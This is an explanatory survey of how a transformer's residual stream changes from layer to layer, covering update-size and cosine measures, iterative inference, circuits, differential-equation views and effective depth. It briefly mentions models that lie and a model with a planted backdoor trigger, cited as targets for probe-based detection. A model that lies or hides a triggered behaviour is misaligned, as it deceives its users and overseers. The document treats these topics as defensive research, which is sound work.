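# How a Language Model's Internal State Changes from Layer to Layer, and What the Changes Reveal

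## The residual stream and how a path through the layers is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which process the text through a series of layers. GPT-3, for example, has 96. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) and adds it to a running total instead of replacing that total. The model computes its prediction from the total after the last layer.

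Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, anyone with access to the model's internals can find a layer's contribution by subtracting the total before the layer from the total after it. Researchers measure each contribution's length, direction and effect on the developing prediction. They want to know how the layers divide the work, and whether some do very little. They also want to know whether different kinds of thinking, such as recalling a fact, reasoning through a problem or guessing, take different paths through the layers, and whether any such differences are reliable enough to use, for instance to warn that a model is lying.

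### From text to a prediction

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table, learned in training, gives each token a vector, with a few hundred entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each token position then has its own running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the residual stream. The paper describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later layer removes it.

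Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention is the only part that moves information from one token to another. It consists of several parallel heads. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of vectors derived from their streams, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The feed-forward network handles each token separately. It expands the vector onto a wider set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original width. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division in which attention mainly routes and combines information, while the feed-forward network often transforms it and retrieves stored facts.

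Write h(l) for one token's stream as it enters layer l. Then

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part reads the stream after attention has added its output. In the usual pre-norm transformer, both parts read a copy of the stream normalised to a standard size, and the normalisation doesn't change the stream itself. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, can therefore take the difference h(l+1) − h(l) as the layer's contribution. This difference is the layer update, and the sequence of states from the first layer to the last is the token's path through the layers. The final state equals the embedding plus all the updates.

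To get a prediction, the model normalises the final state and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum. If three candidate tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. Researchers can also apply this output step to the state at an intermediate layer, a method called the logit lens.

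### The size and direction of a step

Individual entries of the residual stream mean little because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space and every matrix that interacts with it without changing the model's behavior. Such a rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the common measures rely on those.

The relative update size is the length of the update divided by the length of the state it joins. The division matters because the stream tends to grow with depth, and an update that would swing a short vector right round barely moves a long one. The update-state cosine is the cosine of the angle between update and state: multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). Csordás and colleagues use both measures, as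 do Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*

*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) adds two more measures. The first, directional curvature, is the cosine between successive updates, which shows whether the path continues in the same direction or turns. The name is awkward because a value of 1 means no bend. The second, total path length, is the sum of the lengths of all the updates.

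Suppose the stream has just two entries and a token starts at (3, 0), a vector of length 3. Three layers then add (0, 4), (1.5, 2) and (−0.9, −1.2).

| Layer | State before | Update | Relative update size | Update-state cosine | Cosine with previous update | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 / 3 = 1.33 | 0 | none | (3, 4) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | (4.5, 6) |
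| 3 | (4.5, 6) | (−0.9, −1.2) | 1.5 / 7.5 = 0.2 | −1 | −1 | (3.6, 4.8) |

In the interpretation Csordás and colleagues propose, layer 1 writes something new because it moves the state at a right angle to everything already there, layer 2 strengthens the existing content, and layer 3 erases some of it. The total path length is 4 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 8, but the straight-line distance from start to finish is only about 4.8. The path is longer partly because layer 3 reverses some of layer 2's movement.

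In the example, the state points the same way after each of the three layers, so a copy scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8) every time. A later layer that reads only this normalised copy would get the same input whether or not layers 2 and 3 had acted. Those two layers do change how easily later updates can turn the state, because a step of a given length turns a short vector further than a long one. In a trained model, updates rarely line up with the state this exactly, and they strengthen some of its content more than the rest.

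An update is also hard to interpret without the state it starts from. Adding the vector (1.5, 2) to the state (3, 4) strengthens what is already there. Adding it to (−3, −4) erases half of that state, and adding it to (4, −3) writes something new in a perpendicular direction. The update is half the length of the starting state in all three cases. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) raises this as an objection to error detectors that use only updates.

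### What the measures can miss

Real residual streams are much harder to interpret than a two-entry vector. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as well supported but not established, models represent more features (directions that stand for concepts) than the stream has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles and some overlap. If the state (5, 0) holds one feature and a layer writes an unrelated feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between the state and the update is 0.6. The layer then appears to strengthen the existing feature, even though it has added new content.

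The opposite mistake, taking a change to existing features for new content, can happen even when features don't overlap. Suppose the state (3, 4) holds two features, one per entry, and a layer adds (−2, 1.5). The update removes most of the first feature, strengthens the second and writes nothing new, yet its cosine with the state is exactly 0. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that superposition weakens their reading, and add that the cosine does not reveal new content when the same update also strengthens or erases existing features. The cosine can therefore suggest that an update writes or erases, but confirming this takes other evidence.

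Chance also produces cosines near zero. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so a value of 0.1 is well outside chance even though it can look negligible on a chart. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) averages the absolute value of the cosine. This keeps updates at +0.3 and −0.3 from cancelling out, but it hides whether each update strengthened or erased what was already there.

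Some studies instead measure the distance from a state to the final one, which depends on both length and direction. If the final state has length 10, a state of length 4 whose cosine with it is 0.2 lies at a distance of 10. A state of length 8 with a cosine of 0.4 lies at the same distance, though it is better aligned with the final state. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, derive this effect and observe it in the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, where states become better aligned with the final state while the distance hardly changes.

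They also show that many paths bend. They recorded the final states of 1,024 passages per model. At every layer, they counted how many other passages' final states were closer in direction to a passage's current state than its own final state was. They prove that no new final states can enter this set if the path is straight. In the models they studied, new ones did enter, even over stretches of layers where the average count was falling.

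Total path length depends on where the stream is measured. For a model with L layers, recording the stream between layers gives L + 1 points, and also recording it between attention and feed-forward gives 2L + 1. Adding points can never shorten the path. If layer 1 in the example had reached its update of (0, 4) through an attention output of (3, 2) and a feed-forward output of (−3, 2), its contribution to the path length would rise from 4 to 7.2. *Curved Inference II* (2026) uses the finer sampling, and it also measures each step by how far it moves the output scores instead of by its plain length in the stream. Because of such differences, path lengths from different papers are seldom comparable.

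### Depth and token position

A path through the layers tracks the internal state at a single token. The model runs all its layers again for each token it generates, so the state can also be tracked from token to token. The literature uses the word "trajectory" for both the change across layers at one token, such as from layer 5 to layer 6, and the change across tokens at one layer, such as from the fifth token to the sixth.

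To separate work done across layers from work done across answer tokens, Curth and colleagues give the model short family stories that end in an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the correct continuation is one token, "daughter". The model has to reach the answer in a single pass, so any extra work on a harder story must show up across layers rather than in further tokens of the answer.

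Damirchi and colleagues combine layers and tokens in a single sequence. They list all the updates of the first token from the bottom layer to the top, then all those of the second token, and so on, so that 20 tokens in a 32-layer model produce a sequence of 640 updates. A classifier trained on that sequence can use patterns across depth, across the text, or both, and we can't tell from its success alone which it used. According to *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) average the final layer's states over each part of an argument and follow those averages from part to part. Their "velocity" is therefore movement through a text rather than through the layers.

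In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compute the average state for true statements and the average state for false ones at each layer, then track how the direction from one average to the other turns with depth. That direction summarises many statements and does not show the path of any one of them, so they trace single statements separately.

### Probes, AUROC and activation patching

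A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. A static probe uses the state at one layer or a few fixed layers, while an update-based signal uses the changes that layers make to the state. A successful probe shows that the states contain the information but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it.

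The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Barez and colleagues cite a simple probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) that had an AUROC above 0.99 for detecting when a model with a planted harmful behaviour had encountered the trigger for that behaviour.

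Activation patching tests whether an internal state affects a model's output by copying that state from one run into another. Curth and colleagues change one word in a family story, for example "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changes too. They then rerun the altered story, replace one token's state at one layer with the state saved from the original story, and let the later layers run. If the original answer comes back, that state carried the information that determined it. Patching the changed word restores the original answer in the early layers, while patching the final token restores it in the late ones. The layers where the effect shifts from one token to the other show where attention moved the information between them.

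Patching can also show that two changes occur together without showing that one causes the other. Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of a few attention heads from runs where the model was told to lie into runs where it was told to be honest. The answers shifted towards lying, and the direction separating true from false statements also rotated. They conclude that the two changes have a common cause, but do not claim that the rotation causes the lying.

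## Why residual connections favour small corrective steps

Residual connections let each layer add to a running state. They became standard in image classifiers called residual networks (ResNets) before researchers used them in transformers. ResNets often kept most of their accuracy when researchers removed a single block of layers or shuffled neighbouring blocks. This suggested that successive layers refine one answer rather than each computing something new, an idea now called the iterative inference hypothesis. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) gave the idea a mathematical form that applies to any network with residual connections, including transformers.

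### A layer as a step downhill

The argument concerns the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A language model's loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and rises as the probability falls.

Suppose we decode the state h(l) with the logit lens. The resulting prediction has a loss, L(h(l)). The gradient of this loss, g(l), is a vector that points in the direction in which a small change to the state would raise the loss fastest. If layer l adds the update u(l), a first-order Taylor expansion gives

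L(h(l+1)) ≈ L(h(l)) + u(l) · g(l)

The dot stands for the same sum of products as in the cosine. That sum is negative when the update points more than 90 degrees away from the gradient, and in that case the loss falls. Repeating the expansion for all N layers gives

final loss ≈ L(h(1)) + u(1) · g(1) + u(2) · g(2) + … + u(N) · g(N)

Training lowers the final loss, so it favours updates that make the terms on the right negative. Each layer then resembles a step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, except that the step changes the internal state instead of the weights. The layers can only learn from training examples which directions usually reduce the loss, because computing the gradient itself would require the correct answer.

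The prediction is weaker than the comparison with gradient descent suggests. It requires only that an update lie more than 90 degrees from the gradient, as half of all possible directions do, so the update can still be far from the direction of steepest descent. Training also lowers only the sum of the layers' effects on the loss, so one layer can raise the loss at its own depth if later layers more than make up for it.

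The approximation fails when updates are large, because the gradient changes along the way. Suppose the state is a single number x, the loss is x², and x starts at 1, where the gradient is 2. For an update of −0.1, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.2, and the actual fall is 0.19. For an update of −2, which also points against the gradient but is twice the length of the state, the formula predicts a fall of 4. But this update moves the state to −1, where the loss is the same as before.

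### Do real updates point downhill?

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the prediction on four ResNets trained to sort small images into ten classes. The average cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative at every block, especially the later ones, and was about −0.1 at the last block of a 110-layer network. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, which is too large a change for the approximation to hold. The researchers concluded that early blocks mainly build new representations and later blocks mainly refine them.

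The late blocks had most of their effect on borderline images, where a change of less than 10 percent in probability would flip the answer between right and wrong. Running the last block of the 110-layer network 20 extra times, with its output scaled to keep the state from exploding, raised accuracy on borderline test images from 43 to 53 percent. There were about 51 such images, so the gain amounts to about five images. The loss on the full test set rose.

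If late blocks all do the same job, one block used repeatedly should be able to replace them. Simply sharing the weights made the 110-layer network perform badly. Sharing worked better once each repetition had its own normalisation settings. Test error was then 6.62 percent, compared with 6.99 percent for an ordinary network with about as many weights and 6.13 percent for the full network, which had three times as many. The late blocks' computations therefore overlap a good deal, but the blocks are not interchangeable.

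In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the cosine test on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model. At every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95 percent of the time, but the cosines never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. Chance does not plausibly explain this result, because only 5 percent of random vector pairs of the same dimension had a cosine below −0.0006, while virtually all the real cosines were below that.

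The chance level is so low because each comparison treats a whole passage as a single vector of 8,388,608 entries (2,048 tokens with 4,096 entries each). The cosine for a passage can therefore be negative even if the cosines at many of its individual tokens are positive.

The square of the cosine gives the share of an update's squared length that lies along the gradient. For a cosine of 0.05, that share is 0.25 percent. The other 99.75 percent has no first-order effect on the loss, and the cosine doesn't show what it is for, though it may hold information that later layers use. An update with a small cosine can still have a large effect on the loss, because the effect also depends on the lengths of the update and the gradient.

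### Why later steps shrink even without refinement

Simply adding each layer's output to the existing state can produce small updates late in a network and neighbouring states that point in nearly the same direction, so these patterns aren't enough to show that the network is refining its state.

Suppose we ignore the embedding, and every update has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. By Pythagoras' theorem, each update adds 1 to the squared length of the state, so after l layers the state has length √l. The next update is then 1/√l times as long as the state, and the cosine between the states before and after it is √(l/(l+1)).

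| Layers so far | Length of state | Relative size of next update | Cosine between neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.894 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.970 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.992 |

In this example, every layer writes entirely new content without refining anything. Shrinking relative updates and near-identical states at neighbouring layers are therefore not, on their own, evidence of learned refinement.

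Several papers derive versions of this result. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter et al., 2025) obtains the same growth on average for independent random updates. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) shows that the variance of a pre-norm transformer's output, which is proportional to the output's squared length, grows linearly with the number of layers. *ResiDual* (2023) shows that if updates are independent and equally large, the normalised copy that the layers read changes at layer k by an amount proportional to 1/√k, so adding one more layer to a deep model hardly alters its output.

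Real models depart from the idealised curve. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found a sharp drop in relative update size near the middle and larger updates again in the last few layers. Updates are also not all perpendicular. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the updates of different layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, updates from adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, while those from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively aligned. If adjacent updates in our example have a cosine of −0.2, the state reaches a length of 6.2 after 64 layers instead of 8, but later updates still shrink relative to the state.

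Patrawala and colleagues interpret the negative cosines as "propose-and-reject", in which one layer writes candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. Models learn this behaviour during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5 percent of training, but it had begun to appear by 21 percent. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. These steps are corrective in a different sense from those in the first-order argument, because they undo part of the previous layer's output whether or not that improves the prediction.

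### Why later layers don't simply write more

A late layer could have as much influence as an early one by writing a longer update. In the example, the fifth update is half as long as the state it joins. The 65th would need a length of 4 instead of 1 to match that ratio.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) explains why training discourages large updates. A layer in a pre-norm transformer always receives an input of standard size, so it needs larger weights to produce a longer output. Weight decay, a routine part of training, penalises large weights, usually in proportion to their squares. Making the output four times as long by scaling up only the layer's output matrix would multiply the penalty on that matrix by 16. Normalisation also hides the length of each token's stream from the layer, so the layer can match its update to that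 length only on average. The update will be too small for tokens with unusually long streams and too large for those with short ones.

Trained models partly compensate for the stream's growth by making later updates longer. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) reports that the stream in GPT-2 XL lengthens by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, and that the attention and feed-forward outputs lengthen with it. If the updates were perpendicular to the state, this growth rate would keep their length relative to the state steady at about 0.3. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that the stream grows because a layer doesn't receive the stream's true length and so has trouble cancelling old content exactly, but can make that content relatively small by adding new content of greater length.

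Franke and colleagues also point out a gap in the weight-decay argument. After normalisation, the model multiplies each entry by a trainable gain, and training often exempts these gains from weight decay. A layer can therefore lengthen its output through the gains without increasing the weight-decay penalty, which they think probably explains the large late outputs. Even so, the outputs may not grow enough to keep up with the stream. In the models that *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) examines, the variance of the stream grows substantially with depth, while that of the attention and feed-forward outputs grows only moderately.

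Figliolia and Millidge accept that late layers may have weak effects because they make useful refinements, but argue that the architecture itself may be the cause. Their design, which makes a layer's effect independent of the stream's length, lowered training loss at all five depths they tried, with the largest gains in the deepest models. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested a simpler remedy that scales down each layer's normalised input according to the layer's depth, but found that later layers contributed no more than before. Growth in the stream's length may therefore be only part of the cause.

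### Circuits that span several layers

The main alternative to iterative inference is the circuit hypothesis, which *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) describes as the view that individual components perform specialised roles along distinct pathways. On this view, one layer might add information that doesn't affect the prediction until a particular component several layers later uses it.

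The best-known example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues (2023) found in GPT-2 small, in which each stage depends on the one before it. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use that information to steer later heads, called name movers, away from "John", and the name movers then copy "Mary" into the prediction.

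The same circuit also provides some evidence for iterative inference. Backup name movers, which are in later layers, contribute little on this task until someone disables the ordinary name movers, and then take over much of their work. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that the backup heads also start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the ordinary name movers normally read. Heads in different layers can thus do the same job in response to the same signal. In GPT-2 Medium, Rushing and Nanda fed one head's output back into its own input, and the head then raised the correct token's score by less, which suggests that its output also signals that the job is done.

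Some attention heads are counterevidence to the idea that each layer refines a guess in small steps. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, don't seem to have backups, although this observation is anecdotal. S-inhibition heads are hard to describe as refining a guess, because they contribute through the heads that come after them.

A model can recover from damage without another component taking over. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation scales up everything that remains, including other contributions to the correct token. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that this makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.

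Balef and colleagues call the two hypotheses "non-competing", and the name-copying circuit shows how both can be true of one model. The S-inhibition heads must act before the name movers, while the name movers and their backups have overlapping functions. This is consistent with the first-order argument, which constrains only the total change in loss. An S-inhibition head can leave the loss at its own layer unchanged, or raise it, if the name movers then lower it.

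Gradient tests can't easily distinguish corrective steps from preparatory ones. If the gradient is computed through the remaining layers, a preparatory step can also have a negative cosine with it, because the step lowers the final loss through its effect on later components.

### Depth as time in a differential equation

Gradual refinement can also be formalised by treating depth as time. A differential equation gives the velocity of a moving point at every position and moment. Euler's method approximates the point's path with short straight steps, each equal to the current velocity multiplied by a small interval of time. A residual layer has the same form, with its update as the step. *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* (2026) traces the idea to a 2017 paper by E on ResNets. Both it and *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers* (2025) write a transformer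 layer as an Euler step of size 1 and use the comparison to speed up training. The first divides the layers among many processors, and the second uses versions of the network with fewer layers.

A residual network can follow a differential equation closely only if its steps are short and neighbouring layers compute nearly the same function. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) bounds the gap between the equation and a network of N layers whose updates are divided by N. The bound shrinks as N grows only if the layers change smoothly with depth.

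In one example, each of the N layers has a single weight, alternately 1 and −1, and adds 1/N times the square of that weight. Every square is 1, so the network moves a total of 1. The matching differential equation also passes through the weights between 1 and −1, whose squares are smaller, so its solution moves only 1/3, and adding layers doesn't close this gap.

Whether trained networks are smooth in this sense depends partly on how training starts. Sander and colleagues prove that when layers are purely linear, the weights of neighbouring layers stay close throughout training if they start close and the initial loss is small. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers. Weights stayed smooth across depth when all layers began with identical weights, but not when each began with its own random weights. Accuracy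 was better in the non-smooth cases. Language models normally start from independent random weights.

The measurements by Patrawala and colleagues also count against a smooth path. Short steps along a smooth curve point in almost the same direction, so adjacent updates should have a cosine near 1, but they found −0.2. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) offers a looser version of the theory and extends it to transformers. Here the equation describes the average effect of many layers, so individual updates can point in quite different directions even though the path as a whole is smooth.

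## The size and direction of updates in trained models

In many trained models, the size of updates relative to the state drops suddenly partway through the network. At about the same depth, updates switch from erasing existing content to strengthening it. If every layer instead wrote unrelated content of the same length, updates would shrink smoothly relative to the state and stay perpendicular to it.

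### A change near the middle of the network

Csordás and colleagues measured both quantities in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, on ten grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Relative update size was fairly constant through the first half of the network, before the sharp drop and late rise described earlier. The drop was steepest in attention. If the updates were unrelated and equal in length, their relative size would instead decline gradually, from 0.32 times the length of the state after 10 layers to 0.16 after 40 and 0.11 after 80.

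The cosine similarity between the update and the state was near zero in the first layer, positive for the next few layers, and then mostly negative until the middle of the network, where it turned positive again. Unrelated updates would have an average cosine of zero at every depth, so their accumulation doesn't explain these changes of sign.

Comparing whole states instead of updates hides the pattern, because neighbouring states in the same model all have high cosine similarity, often close to 1. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of transformer states to point in a narrow range of directions, but it also happens because each state is the previous state plus an update.

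The cosine's change of sign is more consistent across models than the drop in size. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B showed both. In Qwen 3, the later layers' contributions were steadier, especially in the 14B model, and the early layers of the 32B model contributed less than the late ones. The cosine followed much the same pattern in every model that Csordás and colleagues tested.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured where the average cosine changes sign in 12 models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including versions trained to write long chains of reasoning, on three datasets. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, it turned from negative to positive between 56 and 75 percent of the way through the layers. The exception was a maths model on GSM8K, where the change came at 43 percent.

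On their family stories, Curth and colleagues saw similar trends in most of the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama and Qwen models they tried. Later updates were smaller relative to the state and more closely aligned with it. The main exception was Phi-1, where the cosine trend appeared to reverse. However, updates in the middle layers were nearly perpendicular to the state, so they did not clearly erase it. The plots leave out the first quarter of the layers, so they can't confirm the early switch from strengthening to erasing.

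Lombardo and colleagues found that updates were nearly perpendicular to the state throughout the network in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models. The absolute cosine between update and state was lowest in the middle of the network in seven of the models and highest in the final stretch of layers in all eight. That stretch averaged about a fifth of the layers. Updates also grew up to tenfold in the final stretch, where most of their length came from the feed-forward network, and in seven models they became concentrated in fewer directions.

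When cosines are this low, "erasing" and "strengthening" describe only a small part of an update. At a cosine of −0.2, for example, only 4 percent of the update's squared length lies along the state. The rest is perpendicular to the state and doesn't affect the cosine's sign.

### Continuity, acceleration and curved paths

Neuroscientists often study a group of neurons by following its combined activity through time. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) applied this approach to the residual stream, with depth in place of time. The researchers ran 1,000 short Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the last token's residual stream before each attention and feed-forward part, so each passage traced a path of 64 points.

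For each of the stream's 4,096 entries, they measured the correlation across passages between its value at one point and its value at the next. The correlations exceeded 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. Accumulation alone could produce such correlations. If updates are independent and equally variable, the correlation after l updates is √(l/(l+1)), the same formula as for the cosine between neighbouring states. It passes 0.8 after two updates and reaches 0.97 after 16.

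Fernando and Guitchounts also found that the path accelerates, with updates of roughly constant length in the early layers that lengthen most steeply in the last third of the network. Adding up updates of equal length would produce no acceleration, so the acceleration is a property of the trained model. This is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' finding that updates in the same model shrink relative to the stream, because the stream can grow faster than the updates do.

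Fernando and Guitchounts drew the paths using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The paths curved when projected onto the top two directions. They also curved when drawn using a small network trained to compress each state into two numbers.

Accumulation can also produce such a curve. Suppose each layer adds an update of equal length, perpendicular to all the others, so the path enters a new dimension at every layer. If we project the path onto its top two principal directions, the points still lie on a parabola, and those directions account for about three quarters of the variation. A curved path that seems to need only a few dimensions is therefore weak evidence of structured computation.

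The same caution applies to a claim about rotation. Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each entry's value against its rate of change from layer to layer, and the path circled 10.7 times on average. When they shuffled the order of the layers, the average was about zero. But on any such plot, the point moves right while the rate of change is positive and left while it is negative, so a quantity that repeatedly rises and falls tends to circle. Shuffling breaks the link between the value and its rate of change, so the comparison can't rule out this explanation. A better control would plot values made by adding up random updates. Fernando and Guitchounts omit the rotation claim from a later, shorter version of the paper.

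The two versions also differ on whether the stream recovers after a disturbance. Fernando and Guitchounts moved the state to other points on the two-dimensional plane and tracked it through the following layers. The original paper reports good recovery at layers 7, 15 and 23 and highly variable results at layer 0. The later version reports a pull back towards the starting state at layers 0 and 7 but not at later layers, and describes this result as preliminary.

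### Effective depth and its reference value

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated the value that accumulation alone should produce and compared 16 models with it. Their measure, effective depth, is roughly the number of distinct states the stream passes through. Hu and colleagues use the same term for the layer where the cosine changes sign.

The calculation of effective depth starts from a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Gahtan and colleagues ran 10,000 web passages through each model, averaged the residual stream over each passage's tokens at every layer, and subtracted the mean over all passages. Effective depth therefore describes whole passages, not the path of a single token.

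The dot products between a layer's states for every pair of passages form a table that shows which passages the layer represents as alike. The CKA of two layers is the cosine between their tables, with each table treated as one long vector. It ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a layer's states together, or scaling them all by the same factor, does not change its CKA with other layers.

For a model with L layers, let ρ(k) be the average CKA between layers that are k apart. Effective depth is

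D = L / (1 + 2 × the sum over k from 1 to L − 1 of (1 − k/L) × ρ(k))

There are L − k pairs of layers at distance k, so D equals 1 divided by the average CKA over all L² ordered pairs, including each layer paired with itself. D is 1 if all the layers have identical states and L if their states are entirely unrelated.

To find the value that accumulation alone would give, suppose that the updates of different layers are uncorrelated across passages and that all have the same covariance matrix C, which records how their entries vary together. The state after layer l is the sum of l updates, so its covariance is l × C. The state after a later layer m has covariance m × C. The two states share the first l updates, so the covariance between them is l × C. CKA equals the squared size of this shared covariance divided by the product of the sizes of the two states' own covariances. The size of C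 cancels, which leaves

CKA(l, m) = l² / (l × m) = l/m

This is the square of the cosine √(l/m) between the same two states in the earlier example with perpendicular updates.

The similarities between layer m and all earlier layers add up to (1 + 2 + … + (m − 1))/m, or (m − 1)/2. Summed over every m, this gives L(L − 1)/4. Counting each pair in both orders doubles it to L(L − 1)/2, and adding 1 for each layer paired with itself brings the total to L(L + 1)/2. The denominator in the formula for D is this total divided by L, which is (L + 1)/2. Therefore

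D = L / ((L + 1)/2) = 2L/(L + 1)

With three layers, the similarities are 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, the denominator is 2, and D is 1.5. With 32 layers, D is 1.94. D stays below 2 for any number of layers, even though every layer writes unrelated content.

The measure can detect greater variety among layers. Gahtan and colleagues obtained an effective depth of 31.9 for artificial data with 32 layers whose states were perpendicular to one another. Independent random states gave only 8.3, because CKA overestimates the similarity of unrelated data in samples of this size.

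Fifteen of the 16 language models fell 20 to 44 percent below the reference value, so their states are more alike than accumulation alone would make them. The table shows at least one model from each family. For the last column, Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token's state to the same length before averaging.

| Model | Layers | Reference value | Effective depth | Gap below reference | Gap with tokens scaled to equal length |
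|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 1.92 | 1.42 | 26% | 42% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.47 | 24% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.54 | 21% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.09 | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 1.97 | 1.34 | 32% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 1.96 | 2.30 | −18% | 34% |

### Correlated updates

The reference value depends on two assumptions, that updates are equally large and that they are uncorrelated. Gahtan and colleagues relaxed each one separately to see which accounts for the gap.

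Giving the updates their measured sizes did not close the gap. The gap widened in 15 of the 16 models, and all 16 still fell below the new reference, by 17 to 77 percent. Including the initial embedding made little difference. The widening makes sense if late updates are long, because long updates move the state further from where it was and should make it more distinct.

Adding the measured similarities between updates instead lowered the reference below the measured effective depth in every model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the measured effective depth is 1.48, and the reference is about 2.5 with the measured sizes alone and about 1.06 with the similarities as well. Correlated updates therefore more than explain the gap between the sizes-only reference and the measured depth, so average sizes and similarities don't fully describe how real updates combine.

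For six models, Gahtan and colleagues report average CKAs of 0.60 to 0.85 between neighbouring updates. These values are compatible with the negative cosines that Patrawala and colleagues found between adjacent updates, because CKA doesn't depend on sign. An update that exactly reverses the one before it has a CKA of 1 with it, since both distinguish the same passages in the same way. Updates that are "correlated" in this sense can therefore point in opposite directions. The overshoot may arise partly because CKA doesn't distinguish updates that reinforce each other from updates that cancel.

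Gahtan and colleagues note that correlated updates fit the iterative inference hypothesis. However, a low effective depth does not prove learned refinement, because models with random weights have similarly low values. With training, effective depth rises from about 1.1 to 1.5 in Llama 3.1 8B and falls from 1.5 to 1.1 in Qwen3.5 4B. All four values are below the reference of 1.94. The untrained values are probably low because a layer with random weights roughly preserves which passages are alike, so its update resembles its input state.

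### First-token spikes and the Gemma outlier

In many language models, the first token's state becomes far longer than those of the other tokens. Gahtan and colleagues found that it was about 310 times as long at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, and that the ratio peaked at about 203 in Mistral 7B. So when they averaged the stream over a passage, this one token could count for as much as hundreds of others.

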